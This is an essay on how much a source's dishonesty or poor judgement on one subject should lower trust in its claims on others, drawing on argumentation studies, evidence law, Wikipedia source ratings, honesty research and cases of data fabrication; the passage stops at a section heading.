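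People seem to take doubts about honesty more seriously than doubts about ability. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) gave 439 college students and 199 other adults a series of scientific claims. Each claim came with an attack on the evidence, the scientist, or both. The personal attacks may have lowered belief as much as the attacks on the evidence did. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants could forgive a suggestion that a researcher was not first-rate, but doubts about motives and past integrity damaged the claims. This is partly reasonable, because the participants couldn't inspect the data and depended on the scientist to report all of it. A reader who had the data should usually care more about a flaw in the experiment than about who paid for it.

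### Rules of discussion or degrees of belief

Pragma-dialectics, a theory developed by the Dutch scholars Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, defines a fallacy as a move that breaks the rules of a critical discussion, in which two people try to settle a difference of opinion by reasoning. Under the freedom rule, neither party may prevent the other from putting forward a position or questioning one.

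Whether a personal attack breaks the rule depends on when it comes. In the opening "confrontation" stage, the parties find out that they disagree. If a doctor says that smoking is harmful and her patient dismisses her because she smokes, the patient has committed a fallacy, because the discussion can't go any further. In the later "argumentation" stage, the parties defend their positions. If a man says that smoking is harmful because his doctor told him so, he has appealed to an authority, and anyone may reply that the doctor smokes.

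Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2009) tested whether ordinary people share these standards. Participants judged all three forms of attack at the confrontation stage less reasonable than a remark that broke no rule. Of the three, they judged the abusive form least reasonable and the "you too" form most reasonable. They were stricter about scientific discussions than about domestic or political ones.

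Lillo-Unglaube and colleagues describe a later experiment on the theory, in which the attacks concerned the limits of a speaker's expertise. In one dialogue, a divorce lawyer predicts a long sentence for a criminal, adding that lawyers know these things, and a friend replies that criminal law is not his field. The theory counts this reply as legitimate. In another, a museum curator says that a renovated building is perfectly safe, and a journalist replies that a curator may know about art but not about building safety. The theory counts this reply as an abusive attack in disguise, since the curator never claimed to be an expert. Participants rated such attacks as neither reasonable nor unreasonable. The theory seems too strict about the journalist, because her readers have only the curator's word that the building is safe and would want to know whether the curator is competent to judge.

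Oaksford and Hahn object that the theory takes too little account of content. They compare two attacks on a candidate who moralises about the family. One is that somebody once saw him arguing with his wife, and the other is that he cheats on her. Both attacks take the same form and could come at the same stage of the same debate, yet the second is much stronger. On a Bayesian account, this is because the hearer learns more about the candidate from it.

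The researchers tested their account by asking 32 psychology students to read short dialogues in which one person leans toward accepting or rejecting an argument and another attacks whoever made it. In one, the attacker says that a man who praised Ford cars "doesn't know the first thing about cars". In others, the attacker points to the arguer's family tie to a contractor, or to the poor statistics of someone who had criticized statistics. As a control, the researchers used an attack that broke no rule, aimed at a scientist who vouched for her own integrity after twice being caught tampering with results. Students rated how convinced the listener should be after the attack, and later rated how convinced he had been before it.

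On average, belief in the attacked claim fell from 50% to 37%, and from 71% to 52% where the listener had strongly believed it. The three supposed fallacies had about as much effect as the control, which is hard to explain if people discount arguments that break the freedom rule. A Bayesian model in which the attack cuts the speaker's reliability from 99% to 50% accounted for 96% of the variation in the average ratings, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers adjusted four numbers to fit eight averages. They also used only one scenario for each kind of attack. More importantly for the electrician, every attack was relevant, because it concerned the subject under discussion or a motive to mislead about it, so the experiment doesn't show whether people ignore irrelevant attacks.

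Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012), in *Because Hitler did it!*, studied the seemingly irrelevant argument that a proposal must be bad because Adolf Hitler favoured it. In Bayesian terms, Hitler's support is evidence against a proposal if he supported a larger share of bad proposals than of good ones. Someone who knows nothing else about a policy could then reasonably think worse of it, but Hitler's support should hardly matter to someone who knows that the policy was to build motorways and can judge motorways directly. Across three experiments, people's ratings of the argument followed the probabilities that the Bayesian analysis treats as relevant. The researchers calculated their predictions from the participants' own stated probabilities, so they had no numbers to adjust afterwards to fit the ratings.

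Madsen later applied the same method to living politicians. In *Trump supported it?!* (Madsen, 2016), 252 American voters judged whether an unnamed policy was good after learning that a presidential candidate had supported or attacked it. They were to assume beforehand a 50% chance that it was good. Support from Bernie Sanders raised their average belief to 65%. Support from Donald Trump lowered it to 31%, and an attack from him raised it to 64%. Most of the participants supported the Democrats, and on average they gave Trump less than 20 out of 100 for both trustworthiness and expertise.

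The voters had also estimated how often various kinds of people would support good and bad policies:

| Kind of source | Would support a good policy | Would support a bad policy |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy and expert | 80% | 23% |
| Trustworthy, not expert | 58% | 42% |
| Expert, not trustworthy | 35% | 60% |
| Neither | 18% | 71% |

Putting these averages and Trump's average ratings into Bayes' rule gives 31%, the same as the voters' average answer. The voters thought that ignorance makes a source less informative and that untrustworthiness makes its claims evidence for the opposite. This may be sensible in politics, where a candidate with opposite aims can be a good guide to what a voter will dislike. It would be a poor rule for wiring, because whether a joint overheats doesn't depend on anyone's aims, and a liar who wants customers will warn about real hazards as well as imaginary ones.

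Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, repeated van Eemeren's kind of experiment but measured how much each attack changed people's beliefs, instead of asking whether it was reasonable. They concluded that pragma-dialectical theory could not explain the results, and that people are "extremely sensitive" to whether a fact about the speaker is relevant to the claim. The older findings about reasonableness may also be correct, because a hearer can, without contradiction, think a remark out of order and still learn something from it.

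*Rational argument, rational inference* points out that the two kinds of standard also have different purposes. An argument can go wrong because its evidence is weak, or because one side won't let the other speak. An assistant that told the homeowner about the moon page and gave it a small weight would satisfy both standards. An assistant that refused to discuss the warning because of who wrote it would break the freedom rule and lose whatever evidence the warning contained.

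### What courts allow

Courts have had to turn these distinctions into rules. English judges long ago adopted the maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*, "false in one thing, false in everything". In its strict form, it requires jurors to disregard all the testimony of a witness who has lied about one point. American judges who still use it generally tell jurors that if a witness knowingly lied about something important, they may reject the rest of the testimony or accept the parts they believe.

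Courts weakened the maxim because witnesses often lie for reasons that affect only one part of their testimony. A man who lies to hide an affair may still describe a car crash accurately. The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore thought the maxim worthless even when it merely permitted jurors to disbelieve a witness, since they were already free to do so. In a 1950 opinion, the federal judge Learned Hand wrote that nothing is more common in judicial decisions than to believe some but not all of what a witness says.

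English criminal law had a similar doctrine about defendants, that character is indivisible. In a 1939 case, a man on trial for indecent assault presented evidence of his good behaviour towards women, and the court allowed the prosecution to bring up his convictions for dishonesty. In *Evidence of Bad Character in Criminal Proceedings* (2001), the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, listed the doctrine among the law's defects. Parliament replaced the old rules two years later.

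The US Federal Rules of Evidence treat honesty differently from other character traits. Rule 404 bars using a person's character to show that he acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. A prosecutor can't argue that a defendant probably committed this burglary because he is the kind of person who commits burglary, though past acts may be admitted for other purposes, such as proving motive or identity. The rule has exceptions for defendants who offer evidence of their own good character and for attacks on a witness's truthfulness.

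Rule 608 covers attacks on a witness's truthfulness that don't involve a conviction. Other people may testify that the witness is untruthful or has a reputation for it. The judge may also let a lawyer ask during cross-examination about particular acts that bear on truthfulness. If the witness denies them, the lawyer can't introduce other evidence of those acts to attack the witness's truthfulness. This keeps the trial from becoming a series of smaller trials about the witness's past.

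Under Rule 609, what happens to a past conviction depends on the crime:

| Past conviction of a witness | Treatment under Rule 609 |
|---|---|
| Any crime that required proof of a dishonest act or false statement | The court must admit it, however light the sentence |
| Another crime punishable by more than a year in prison | The court must admit it unless the risk of unfair prejudice and similar harms substantially outweighs its value as evidence. If the witness is the defendant in a criminal trial, its value must outweigh the prejudice to him |
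| Another, less serious crime | The rule gives no ground for admitting it |
| Any of these crimes, more than ten years after conviction or release, whichever is later | The court may admit it only if its value substantially outweighs the prejudice |

Suppose the electrician testifies about a fire he saw start in an aluminium-wired house. If he had a recent conviction for defrauding customers, the jury would hear about it. If he had posted the moon page as a hoax to make money, the judge might allow a question about it under Rule 608. If he sincerely believes the landings never happened, the page has no bearing on his truthfulness, so that rule gives no reason to raise it. A lawyer who thought the page showed poor judgement would need another ground for raising it, such as his qualifications if he were testifying as an expert.

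The rules on character evidence serve purposes besides accuracy. In 1948 the US Supreme Court explained that courts exclude evidence of a defendant's bad character because jurors tend to give it too much weight, not because it is irrelevant. In *The Relevance of Bad Character*, Redmayne (2003) uses psychological research and reoffending statistics to question the usual English justification, that such evidence is mostly either irrelevant or too prejudicial. Evidence of good character may have less influence. *How jurors use and misuse character evidence* (2004) found in two mock-jury experiments that such evidence didn't affect judgements of guilt.

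Judges also tell jurors to disregard evidence that should not have been admitted. Bhatia and Oaksford think it highly unlikely that people can stop relevant facts from influencing them in a courtroom, although their experiment concerned everyday arguments, not trials. An assistant has no judge to keep the moon page from it, so it has to give the page the right weight after reading it. The law's distinction between dishonesty and other faults offers some guidance, but it rests on the empirical assumption that a person who lied on a loan application is more likely than others to lie about a fire.

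## What makes two subjects unrelated

When someone is deciding whether to trust a source, two subjects are unrelated if whatever made the source fail on one doesn't affect what it says about the other. This has little to do with how similar the subjects sound. Suppose the electrician doesn't believe his moon page and wrote it because visitors bring him advertising money. He would have the same reason to write about a miracle diet, but no reason to lie to a neighbour who asked when the next lunar eclipse was.

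Subjects that sound alike often share causes of error, so similarity is a reasonable guide when a hearer has no idea why a source failed. If she has some idea why, the cause is a better guide.

### Four causes that subjects can share

In the electrician's hoax, the shared motive was money. Political loyalty and the wish for fame can also affect what a source says on many subjects. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Part of this gap may not be due to bias, since companies may mainly fund studies of drugs they expect to do well. But the gap is still a reason to be careful with company-funded studies of other drugs, such as heart drugs or antidepressants.

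Sources can also use the same faulty method in different subjects. Suppose a political scientist invents the answers to a survey about voting. Readers should distrust her experiment on sleep if nobody else has seen the data, even though sleep has little to do with politics. They have less reason to distrust a paper in which she adds up official election results, because anyone can download the figures and repeat the sum. Someone who relies on anecdotes in one subject may also do so in another. An electrician who thinks copper bracelets cure arthritis because two customers told him so may recommend a brand of circuit breaker because neither of the two he fitted has failed. Readers have less reason to doubt him when he says the breaker has a 20-amp rating, because he probably read that on the label.

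Someone who lacks a skill can make errors in any subject that requires it. Suppose 2% of a town's outlets are faulty, and a thermal scanner flags 90% of the faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones. A flagged outlet then has only a 27% chance of being faulty, because sound outlets are far more common. An electrician who tells the owner that the chance is 90% would probably make the same mistake about a positive result from a cancer screening test. But he may still be able to replace the outlet, which doesn't require statistics.

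Readers tend to notice a newspaper's errors only on subjects they know. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Bounded Distrust* (2022), repeats a common observation that newspaper articles about a reader's own field contain statements about as accurate as "wet ground causes rain". If reporters confuse cause and effect because they lack training, their articles on other fields probably contain similar errors that the reader can't see.

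Other errors come from where a source gets its information. Suppose the electrician learned from one internet forum both that NASA faked the moon landings and that aluminium pans cause dementia. His word on either claim is only as reliable as the forum, even though the two sound unrelated. But the forum's errors don't affect his warning about aluminium wiring if he learned it from a trade manual, although that warning sounds closer to the claim about pans.

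Goldman works out how much a person adds by agreeing with someone else. If X and Y both assert a claim H, the likelihood ratio of their agreement is

*[P(X asserts H | H) / P(X asserts H | not H)] × [P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and H) / P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and not H)]*

The second fraction measures what Y adds. It equals 1 if Y is equally likely to follow X whether X is right or wrong, even if Y follows X only 40% of the time. The electrician therefore adds something to the forum's claims only if he rejects a larger share of the false ones than of the true ones.

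A hearer seldom knows for certain why a source failed, but she can estimate how likely the same cause is to affect the new subject. She can use that estimate as the carry-over when deciding how far to lower her trust.

### Choosing between experts

Goldman's main question is how a layperson can justifiably believe one expert over another when she can't judge their subject herself. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use, without claiming that the list is complete. They differ in how closely they depend on the subject:

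| Evidence | Is it specific to the subject? |
|---|---|
| The arguments each expert gives | The content is, but skill in debate is not |
| Agreement from other experts | Yes, and it counts only if they don't simply copy one another |
| Other people's appraisals of the experts, including degrees and licences | Usually |
| The experts' interests and biases | No, because one interest can affect questions on many subjects |
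| Track records | Yes |

Goldman thinks track records may be the layperson's best evidence. Even a layperson who can't judge an expert's present claims can often judge past ones, he argues, because many claims become easy to check later. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a homeowner who doesn't know why a circuit keeps failing can see whether it works after an electrician repairs it. If the repair was meant to prevent a fire, she learns much less from the fact that no fire occurs, because most houses wouldn't have burned down anyway.

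A layperson who can't follow a technical debate may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman counts this as indirect evidence of expertise. He gives much less weight to quick, smooth replies, which a practised debater can produce without knowing more. This polish helps a speaker on any subject, so it is especially misleading when experts speak outside their fields.

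Goldman's list of five does not include failure on another subject. Under his scheme, the moon page would count against the electrician's views on wiring only if it revealed something that is on the list, such as an interest in frightening people.

The later paper *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* contrasts judging the experts with settling the issue oneself. It calls settling it oneself "extremely unpromising" for laypeople, because training gives experts a significant advantage. An assistant that has read widely in the experts' literature is better placed than a layperson to examine the issue directly, and then it has less need to judge the experts.

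### Biased outlets and the lines they don't cross

A source can mislead people on a subject and still be trustworthy about many facts within it. In *Bounded Distrust* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a liberal who distrusts Fox News, a conservative American television channel, and sees it report that a gunman has shot twenty people at Yankee Stadium. Alexander thinks the viewer should believe the report, and should also believe the channel if it shows police announcing the arrest of a Saudi immigrant, even though that story would suit the channel's politics. Alexander has never heard of Fox faking such a thing, and expects that getting caught would cause a giant scandal.

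He attributes this to unwritten rules that biased sources follow. They leave out context and imply falsehoods, but they rarely make up a specific event that others can easily check. His example from the other side of politics is a *Washington Post* article about Abraham Lincoln and Karl Marx. Its reporter wrote that Lincoln was almost certainly a regular reader of Marx, since Lincoln read a newspaper that published Marx. Most of the article's statements were literally true, but a trusting reader would conclude that the two men were friends.

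Alexander argues that a conservative who noticed this could still believe the *Post* when it reported that nobody had rigged the 2020 election, because every major institution had examined the election, while hardly anyone had examined the article about Marx. On this account, a listener needs to distinguish between kinds of statement as well as subjects. For example, an electrician who sells repairs might call aluminium wiring a death trap, but he is less likely to tell a customer falsely that a house on her street burned down last week, because she could walk over and look.

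Alexander admits that learning where the lines are is hard, and that people who lack this skill may be safer distrusting everything than believing everything.

Mowshowitz agrees that such rules exist, and that a hearer can learn a good deal by considering how a lie would hurt the source. But he thinks Alexander's rules describe the media of 1995, or perhaps 2015, better than those of 2022. In his view, outlets now face milder consequences for breaking the rules, and people who feel sure they know what the rules allow often disagree with one another. He would still believe Fox about the shooting, because the claim is specific, viewers would soon find out if it was false, the channel has live footage, and the story doesn't suit its politics. If MSNBC or CNN, which he thinks are keen to report mass shootings, ran a similar story without footage, he would be about 95% sure of it.

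He also warns that a source may break its rules once, when the stakes are high enough to be worth losing its reputation over. A long record of following them is less reassuring in such a case.

The two writers differ most clearly over the election. Mowshowitz thinks the *Post*'s article about it follows the same poor standards as the one about Marx. He is very confident that nobody rigged the election, but for other reasons, including that Donald Trump kept promising proof and never produced any. Trump had every reason to publish good evidence if he had it, so this argument would work even for a reader who no longer knew which journalistic standards the newspaper would violate.

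Neither writer measures how often outlets invent checkable facts, so we can't tell from their essays how far the rules have weakened. On either view, an assistant should consider how easily other people could expose a false statement and how much exposure would harm the source.

### Wikipedia's ratings by topic

Volunteer editors of the English-language Wikipedia have tried to write judgements of this sort down. Their page *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, usually called the perennial sources list, summarises their discussions of outlets they have repeatedly argued about. Under Wikipedia's instructions for the list, an outlet normally qualifies after two significant discussions or one formal request for comment, in which editors give their views and someone sums up the result. Some outlets have several ratings. These come from a copy of the list with entries up to 2025:

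| Outlet | Material | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism | Most subjects, including American hate groups | Generally reliable |
| ADL | Antisemitism, where Israel and Zionism are not involved | No consensus |
| ADL | The Israeli–Palestinian conflict, including related antisemitism | Generally unreliable |
| Anadolu Agency, Turkey's state-run news agency | General topics | No consensus |
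| Anadolu Agency | Controversial topics and international politics | Generally unreliable |
| Atlas Obscura, a travel website | Articles by professional writers | Generally reliable |
| Atlas Obscura | "Places" pages that users write | Generally unreliable |

Wikipedia editors rate the ADL mostly by whether a topic gives it a motive for bias. They concluded that it acts as an advocacy group for Israel and has repeatedly published false or misleading statements about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict without retracting them. They therefore treat its reports on antisemitism differently when those reports concern Israel. Motive also explains why the ratings vary by topic for Anadolu, which critics often call a mouthpiece of the Turkish government.

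Atlas Obscura's professional articles and its users' pages differ in how they are produced. Both may describe the same museum, but an editor oversees only the articles. Wikipedia's editors likewise trust The A.V. Club's reviews of films and television but not the AI-generated articles that its owner began publishing in 2023.

Labels based on topic don't always match the reason a source is unreliable. According to WIRED's *Why Wikipedia Decided to Stop Calling Fox a 'Reliable' Source*, a panel of Wikipedia administrators decided in July 2020 that Fox News was no longer "generally reliable" on politics and science. Its rating on other topics stayed the same. The complaints about science concerned the pandemic and climate change, which had both become political disputes in the United States. But the science label also covers a Fox report about a comet, which the channel has no political reason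 to misreport. A language model would make the same kind of mistake if it decided whether to trust an outlet by topic alone.

### Who draws the boundaries, and how ratings age

Wikipedia's editors rate outlets through discussion, not by counting errors in a sample of an outlet's claims. Their 2022 discussion of Fox News ran to 637,011 bytes of text, as reported in *Discussion report* (2022) in The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper. They agreed on little except that the channel's reliability was unclear. According to the summary on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard, Fox also generally didn't qualify as a "high-quality source" on politics and science. By June 2024, editors rated it generally unreliable on both subjects.

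The people who draw the boundaries may have their own motives. The ADL condemned its new rating as part of a campaign to delegitimise it, and more than 40 Jewish organisations criticised the decision. American conservatives complain that the list is biased against conservative outlets. Because the discussions are public, readers can examine the editors' reasons without trusting the editors. But the list covers only outlets that people have repeatedly questioned, so an outlet's absence is no sign of quality.

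Ratings also go out of date as outlets change owners, writers and methods. The list's entry for AllMovie, a film database, applies only from 2024, because the site has republished Wikimedia content since its sale. A Wikipedia editor who cited it could be citing Wikipedia. Editors mark some entries as resting on "stale discussions", including the one on the news site Axios, which they last discussed in 2020. The entry on Boing Boing, a group blog, has the same mark and dates from 2019. It gives the blog no clear rating but describes one contributor, Cory Doctorow, as generally reliable on copyright law, so anyone relying on the entry should check whether he still writes there.

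Old ratings can be hard to change. Wikipedia's new page patrol source guide says that challenging a source on the perennial sources list is much less likely to produce a new consensus than challenging a rating based on a single discussion.

An assistant whose training data ended in 2021 would know that editors had doubts about Fox on politics and science, but not that they later rated the channel generally unreliable. An assistant would do better to keep the date of each rating and the reason for it. If it has only the label "generally unreliable", it can't work out how far to trust Anadolu on a subject the editors never discussed. If it also knows that the concern is loyalty to the Turkish government, it can ask whether that government has a stake in the answer.

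## Whether dishonesty in one part of life predicts dishonesty in another

A state news agency that slants stories about its own government has little reason to misreport a football score. But some people may be more willing than others to lie about anything, and catching such a person in a lie would be a reason to doubt the rest of what they say. Courts rely on that idea when they let jurors hear about a witness's past conviction for fraud. Psychologists have been testing it since the 1920s.

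### Character and situation

On a view that goes back to Aristotle, honesty is a stable trait, so an honest man will be honest with his customers, his wife and the tax office. Situationists think that circumstances explain more of what people do than character does. Their movement became prominent in psychology in the late 1960s and 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character*.

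*Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris 1998) introduces the case for situationism with a 1972 experiment on helpfulness. Researchers left a dime in the coin-return slot of a public telephone for some callers. A confederate then dropped a folder of papers in each caller's path. Of the 16 callers who found a dime, 14 helped, compared with one of the 25 who didn't. Doris infers from such results that the safest prediction is often that a person will do what most people do in the same situation.

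But the researchers watched each caller only once. Even if a dime makes everybody more helpful, some people could still be more helpful than others with or without it. To measure consistency, researchers have to test the same people more than once.

In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 8,000 schoolchildren several opportunities to cheat. Those who inflated their scores on a written test did not reliably cheat on a puzzle, according to a later law article, *‘…What God and the Angels Know of us?’*. *Moral Character* (2025), a handbook chapter that reviews the psychological research, puts the correlation between a child's honesty in any two situations at only about 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement.

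To see what 0.20 means for a hearer, let *p* be the proportion of children who cheat on each of two tests and *r* the correlation between them. Then

*chance of cheating on the second test after cheating on the first = p + r(1 − p)*

If 30% of children cheat on each test, a child who cheated on the first has a 44% chance of cheating on the second, and a child who didn't has a 24% chance. One act of cheating is therefore evidence about the next, but most children who cheated on the first test would be honest on the second.

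A longer record is much more informative. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.20, a child's result on one test correlates at 0.38 with the average of ten others, and the average of ten tests correlates at 0.71 with the average of another ten. Hartshorne and May's result is therefore compatible with real differences in honesty between children. It also suggests treating someone who has lied on ten occasions very differently from someone who has lied on one.

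Newer research supports the same conclusion. *Moral Character* describes a study in which college students answered questions about their honesty, compassion and fairness over nine days. Their reports from two moments on the same day correlated at 0.35 to 0.74, and their averages for the two halves of the study correlated at 0.66 to 0.97. Those figures probably overstate consistency, because a student who likes to think of himself as honest may say so every time.

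Doris can accept much of this. He allows that people have "local" traits, which produce the same behaviour over time in very similar situations, and denies only that these traits usually add up to general honesty. For a hearer, the disagreement is about how well a lie in one situation predicts lies in different ones.

### Repeated tests of cheating

Psychologists now usually measure dishonesty by paying people for results they report themselves, such as a die roll. Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, in *The Truth About Lies*, combined 565 of these and similar experiments. Comparing average cheating across experiments can show which conditions encourage it, but few experiments test the same people in different tasks.

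Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2024), in *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, tested 1,916 people three times, up to three years apart. In one of the games, described in VICE's *Study Says People Who Cheat Once Are Probably Going To Cheat Again*, participants wrote down a number from one to eight, saw a random number on a screen, and said whether the two matched. Honest players would report a match one time in eight. If 30% of players reported one, about a fifth of those whose numbers didn't match must have lied. Nobody could tell which players had lied, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how consistently people did so. They found strong consistency in most cases, even though they varied the game, the size of the reward, and whether players lied for money or to avoid tedious work.

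All three games paid people for a claim that no one could check. Thielmann argues that earlier studies found little consistency because they compared very different situations. In the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?*, she also warns that "you always have to be careful" about generalising from one situation to another. The result supports the idea that dishonesty carries over between similar temptations, which Doris's account of local traits would also predict. It is still relevant to testimony, because an electrician who says he has replaced 200 scorched outlets is making a profitable claim that the homeowner can't check.

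*How often do you cheat?* (Leisge, Kaczmarek and Schaefer, 2024) describes a smaller experiment with more varied tasks. Its 63 student participants reported how many pairs of pictures they had found differences in, how many of their throws had hit a target, and how long they had lasted in a test of strength. Half of the picture pairs had no differences, and a hidden camera recorded the physical tasks. Eight students overstated their results on none of the tasks, 28 on one, 17 on two and 10 on all three.

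The researchers conclude that the extent of dishonesty is stable across tasks because they did not find more than a small amount of variation, but that is weak evidence in so small a sample. The rates of cheating on the three tasks were 59%, 49% and 56%. If cheating on one task were unrelated to cheating on the others, about 6 students would have been honest every time and 10 would have cheated every time, which is close to the actual 8 and 10. The published counts are also inconsistent, with 103 instances of cheating when added up by task and 92 when added up by student. A student who overstated a score by one throw may also have miscounted rather than cheated.

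Cheating in laboratory games seems to be a poor predictor of conduct elsewhere. *What Deters Crime?* compared cheating on a die task with how likely people said they were to commit seven kinds of crime. The correlation was 0.08 across five countries. It reached 0.20 in Germany and 0.26 in the United States, mainly because of the students in those samples, and was not statistically significant in China, Colombia or Portugal. The correlation may be weak partly because the study relied on people's own answers about crime, and those who cheat on a die task may also lie on a questionnaire.

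Consistent dishonesty doesn't necessarily come from a fixed trait. Across six experiments, *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) found that repeated cheating could turn into continuous cheating. A source who has lied repeatedly may be less honest now than when he first lied.

### Users of an infidelity website

The best-known evidence from working life comes from *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings* (Griffin, Kruger and Maturana, 2019). The researchers used data that hackers released in 2015 from Ashley Madison, a dating website for married people who want affairs. The data covered 36 million accounts, including those of about a million paying users in the United States. The researchers matched names and credit card billing addresses to people in four professional groups, and also counted looser matches based on email addresses.

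For three of the groups, they compared people with a record or accusation of misconduct with similar people who had little or none:

| People with misconduct | Comparison group | Paid accounts | Any account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 960 male Chicago police officers | Officers of similar age and experience in the same district | 2.9% against 1.3% | 7.1% against 3.1% |
| 1,319 male financial advisers | Male advisers of similar experience at the same firm in the same county | 3.3% against 1.4% | 7.4% against 3.9% |
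| 613 defendants in civil fraud and insider-trading cases | Financial advisers of the same sex and similar age in the same county | 4.1% against 2.3% | 8.3% against 3.4% |
| 569 defendants in such cases | Chief executives and finance chiefs of the same sex and similar age at companies within 50 miles | 4.0% against 1.8% | 8.4% against 2.6% |

The defendants were people the US Securities and Exchange Commission had sued. The police officers had at least one complaint that led to discipline or a reprimand, or at least five complaints of any kind, between 2010 and 2018. Their counterparts had at most one complaint, and none that led to either. The gap in site use grew with the number of complaints, from 2.3 percentage points for officers with one to five (which could be chance) to 8.3 points for those with ten or more.

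After adjusting for age and experience, Griffin and colleagues found that the odds of misconduct were 2.4 times as high for officers with paid accounts as for other officers. For advisers, after also adjusting for qualifications, the ratio was 2.2. It rose to 3.2 when the researchers left out advisers with misconduct before 2015. These ratios come from small numbers of people. Roughly 28 of the officers with misconduct had paid accounts, compared with 12 in the comparison group. The difference in paid accounts between defendants and financial advisers was not significant at the 5% level, though the difference in accounts of any kind was.

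The fourth group consisted of 2,654 chief executives and 2,797 finance chiefs of public companies, of whom 95 were paying users. For this group, the researchers counted each year in which the company misstated its accounts or faced a class action from investors. This happened in 5.6% of company-years overall. The rate was 5.6 percentage points higher when the chief executive or finance chief was a user, after controls that included the executives' age and sex and the company's size, debt and profitability. The difference was 5.0 points when the researchers also controlled for state, industry and how common paid accounts were in the company's home county.

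Use of the site by other top executives did not predict company misconduct, and neither did its use across a financial adviser's firm. This makes it less likely that a company culture tolerant of cheating explains both the affairs and the misconduct. However, the researchers could not rule out that companies inclined to misconduct choose executives of a certain kind.

### What "twice as likely" leaves open

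A doubled risk can still be small. If 20 of 1,000 financial advisers have paid accounts, and misconduct occurs among 10% of these users and 5% of the other advisers, then 2 users and 49 others have committed misconduct. An employer who dismissed every user would lose 18 advisers with clean records and keep 49 of the 51 offenders. The 5% is invented, but the executives' results are similar. A company led by a user would still have avoided both kinds of trouble in almost nine years out of ten.

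The effect on the weight of testimony is also modest. The homeowner in the earlier example was unsure whether the electrician was an honest inspector or a salesman who warns everybody. If she puts the chance of a salesman at 5%, a warning raises her belief in the hazard from 20% to 61%. If news of an affair doubles that chance to 10%, the warning raises her belief from 20% to 54%.

Misconduct in the same job is a stronger sign of dishonesty there than misconduct elsewhere. Griffin and colleagues cite earlier research in which advisers with past misconduct were five times as likely as others to offend. If a record of cheating customers made the electrician five times as likely to be a salesman who warns everybody, his warning would raise the homeowner's belief to only 42%.

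These figures may partly reflect something other than dishonesty. The police complaints included excessive force and domestic abuse as well as bribery. An officer who hits a suspect hasn't necessarily lied to anyone, so the link with infidelity could reflect recklessness or contempt for rules. The company results bear more directly on false statements because they include misstated accounts. But a company can misstate its accounts by mistake, and the researchers did not measure how often people in any group said untrue things.

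Uneven detection could distort the results in either direction. A man who pays for an affair by credit card under his real name may be equally careless about hiding misconduct at work, which would make the link look stronger than it is. But the researchers cite estimates that 20% to 40% of men have an affair at some point, so the comparison groups must contain many unfaithful men who never used the site, and probably some undetected offenders, which would hide part of any real link. The University of Texas at Austin's *Marital Infidelity and Professional Misconduct Linked, Study Shows* overgeneralizes when it says that "people who cheat on their spouses" are more likely to commit misconduct, because the study covers only users of one website.

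### Scientists who fabricate data

A fabricated dataset is far more direct evidence about the reliability of a scientist's other datasets than an affair is. The scientist usually had the same motive to publish and the same control over the raw data when producing the others, so most of the conditions that led to the fabrication were present then too.

In the most notorious cases, one fabrication led investigators to many more. In 2012 a committee of the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists reviewed 212 papers by the anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii. It found fabrication in 172, found no sign of it in three, and could not reach a verdict on the other 37. Three Dutch university committees found fraud in 55 publications by the social psychologist Diederik Stapel.

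People who fabricate often are easier to catch, so such cases don't show that most fabricators are repeat offenders. Suppose 95 scientists each fabricate one paper, 5 others each fabricate fifty, and every fabricated paper has a 2% chance of exposing its author. On average, about two of the one-time fabricators and three of the serial ones will be exposed. More than 60% of the exposed fabricators are serial, although only 5% of all fabricators are. The higher figure is the relevant one for a reader deciding whether to trust an exposed fabricator's other papers.

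Scientists trust a colleague's other work less after a retraction, in which a journal formally withdraws a paper. *The career effects of scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) found that citations to a scientist's earlier, unretracted papers fell by about 10% compared with those of similar scientists. Eminent scientists lost more than less eminent ones when the cause was misconduct, but not when it was an honest mistake. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) found an annual citation loss of 6.9% for each earlier paper, but no such loss when the authors had reported the error themselves. This difference makes sense because reporting one's own error is evidence of honesty.

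Citations are an imperfect measure of trust, since a researcher may cite a paper to criticise it or stop citing one to avoid embarrassment. A fall in citations also does not show that the earlier papers were wrong. A 10% penalty, the average across all retractions, would be far too small for someone like Fujii and may be too large for a scientist who made one honest mistake.

How much one fabrication should count against another paper also depends on who produced the data. Stapel gave invented datasets to his doctoral students, so papers by honest co-authors also relied on made-up data. If a colleague had collected and kept the data independently, Stapel's record would be a much weaker reason to doubt the result.

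## Whether poor judgement on one subject predicts poor judgement on others

Suppose an electrician has a web page claiming that the moon landings were faked. If he sincerely believes it, the page casts doubt on his judgement but not on his honesty, unlike a paper whose author, a scientist, knowingly fabricated the data. The electrician has dismissed rock samples, photographs and the word of thousands of engineers, and someone who weighs evidence that badly might also misread the signs of a failing outlet.

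### Belief in one conspiracy theory and belief in others

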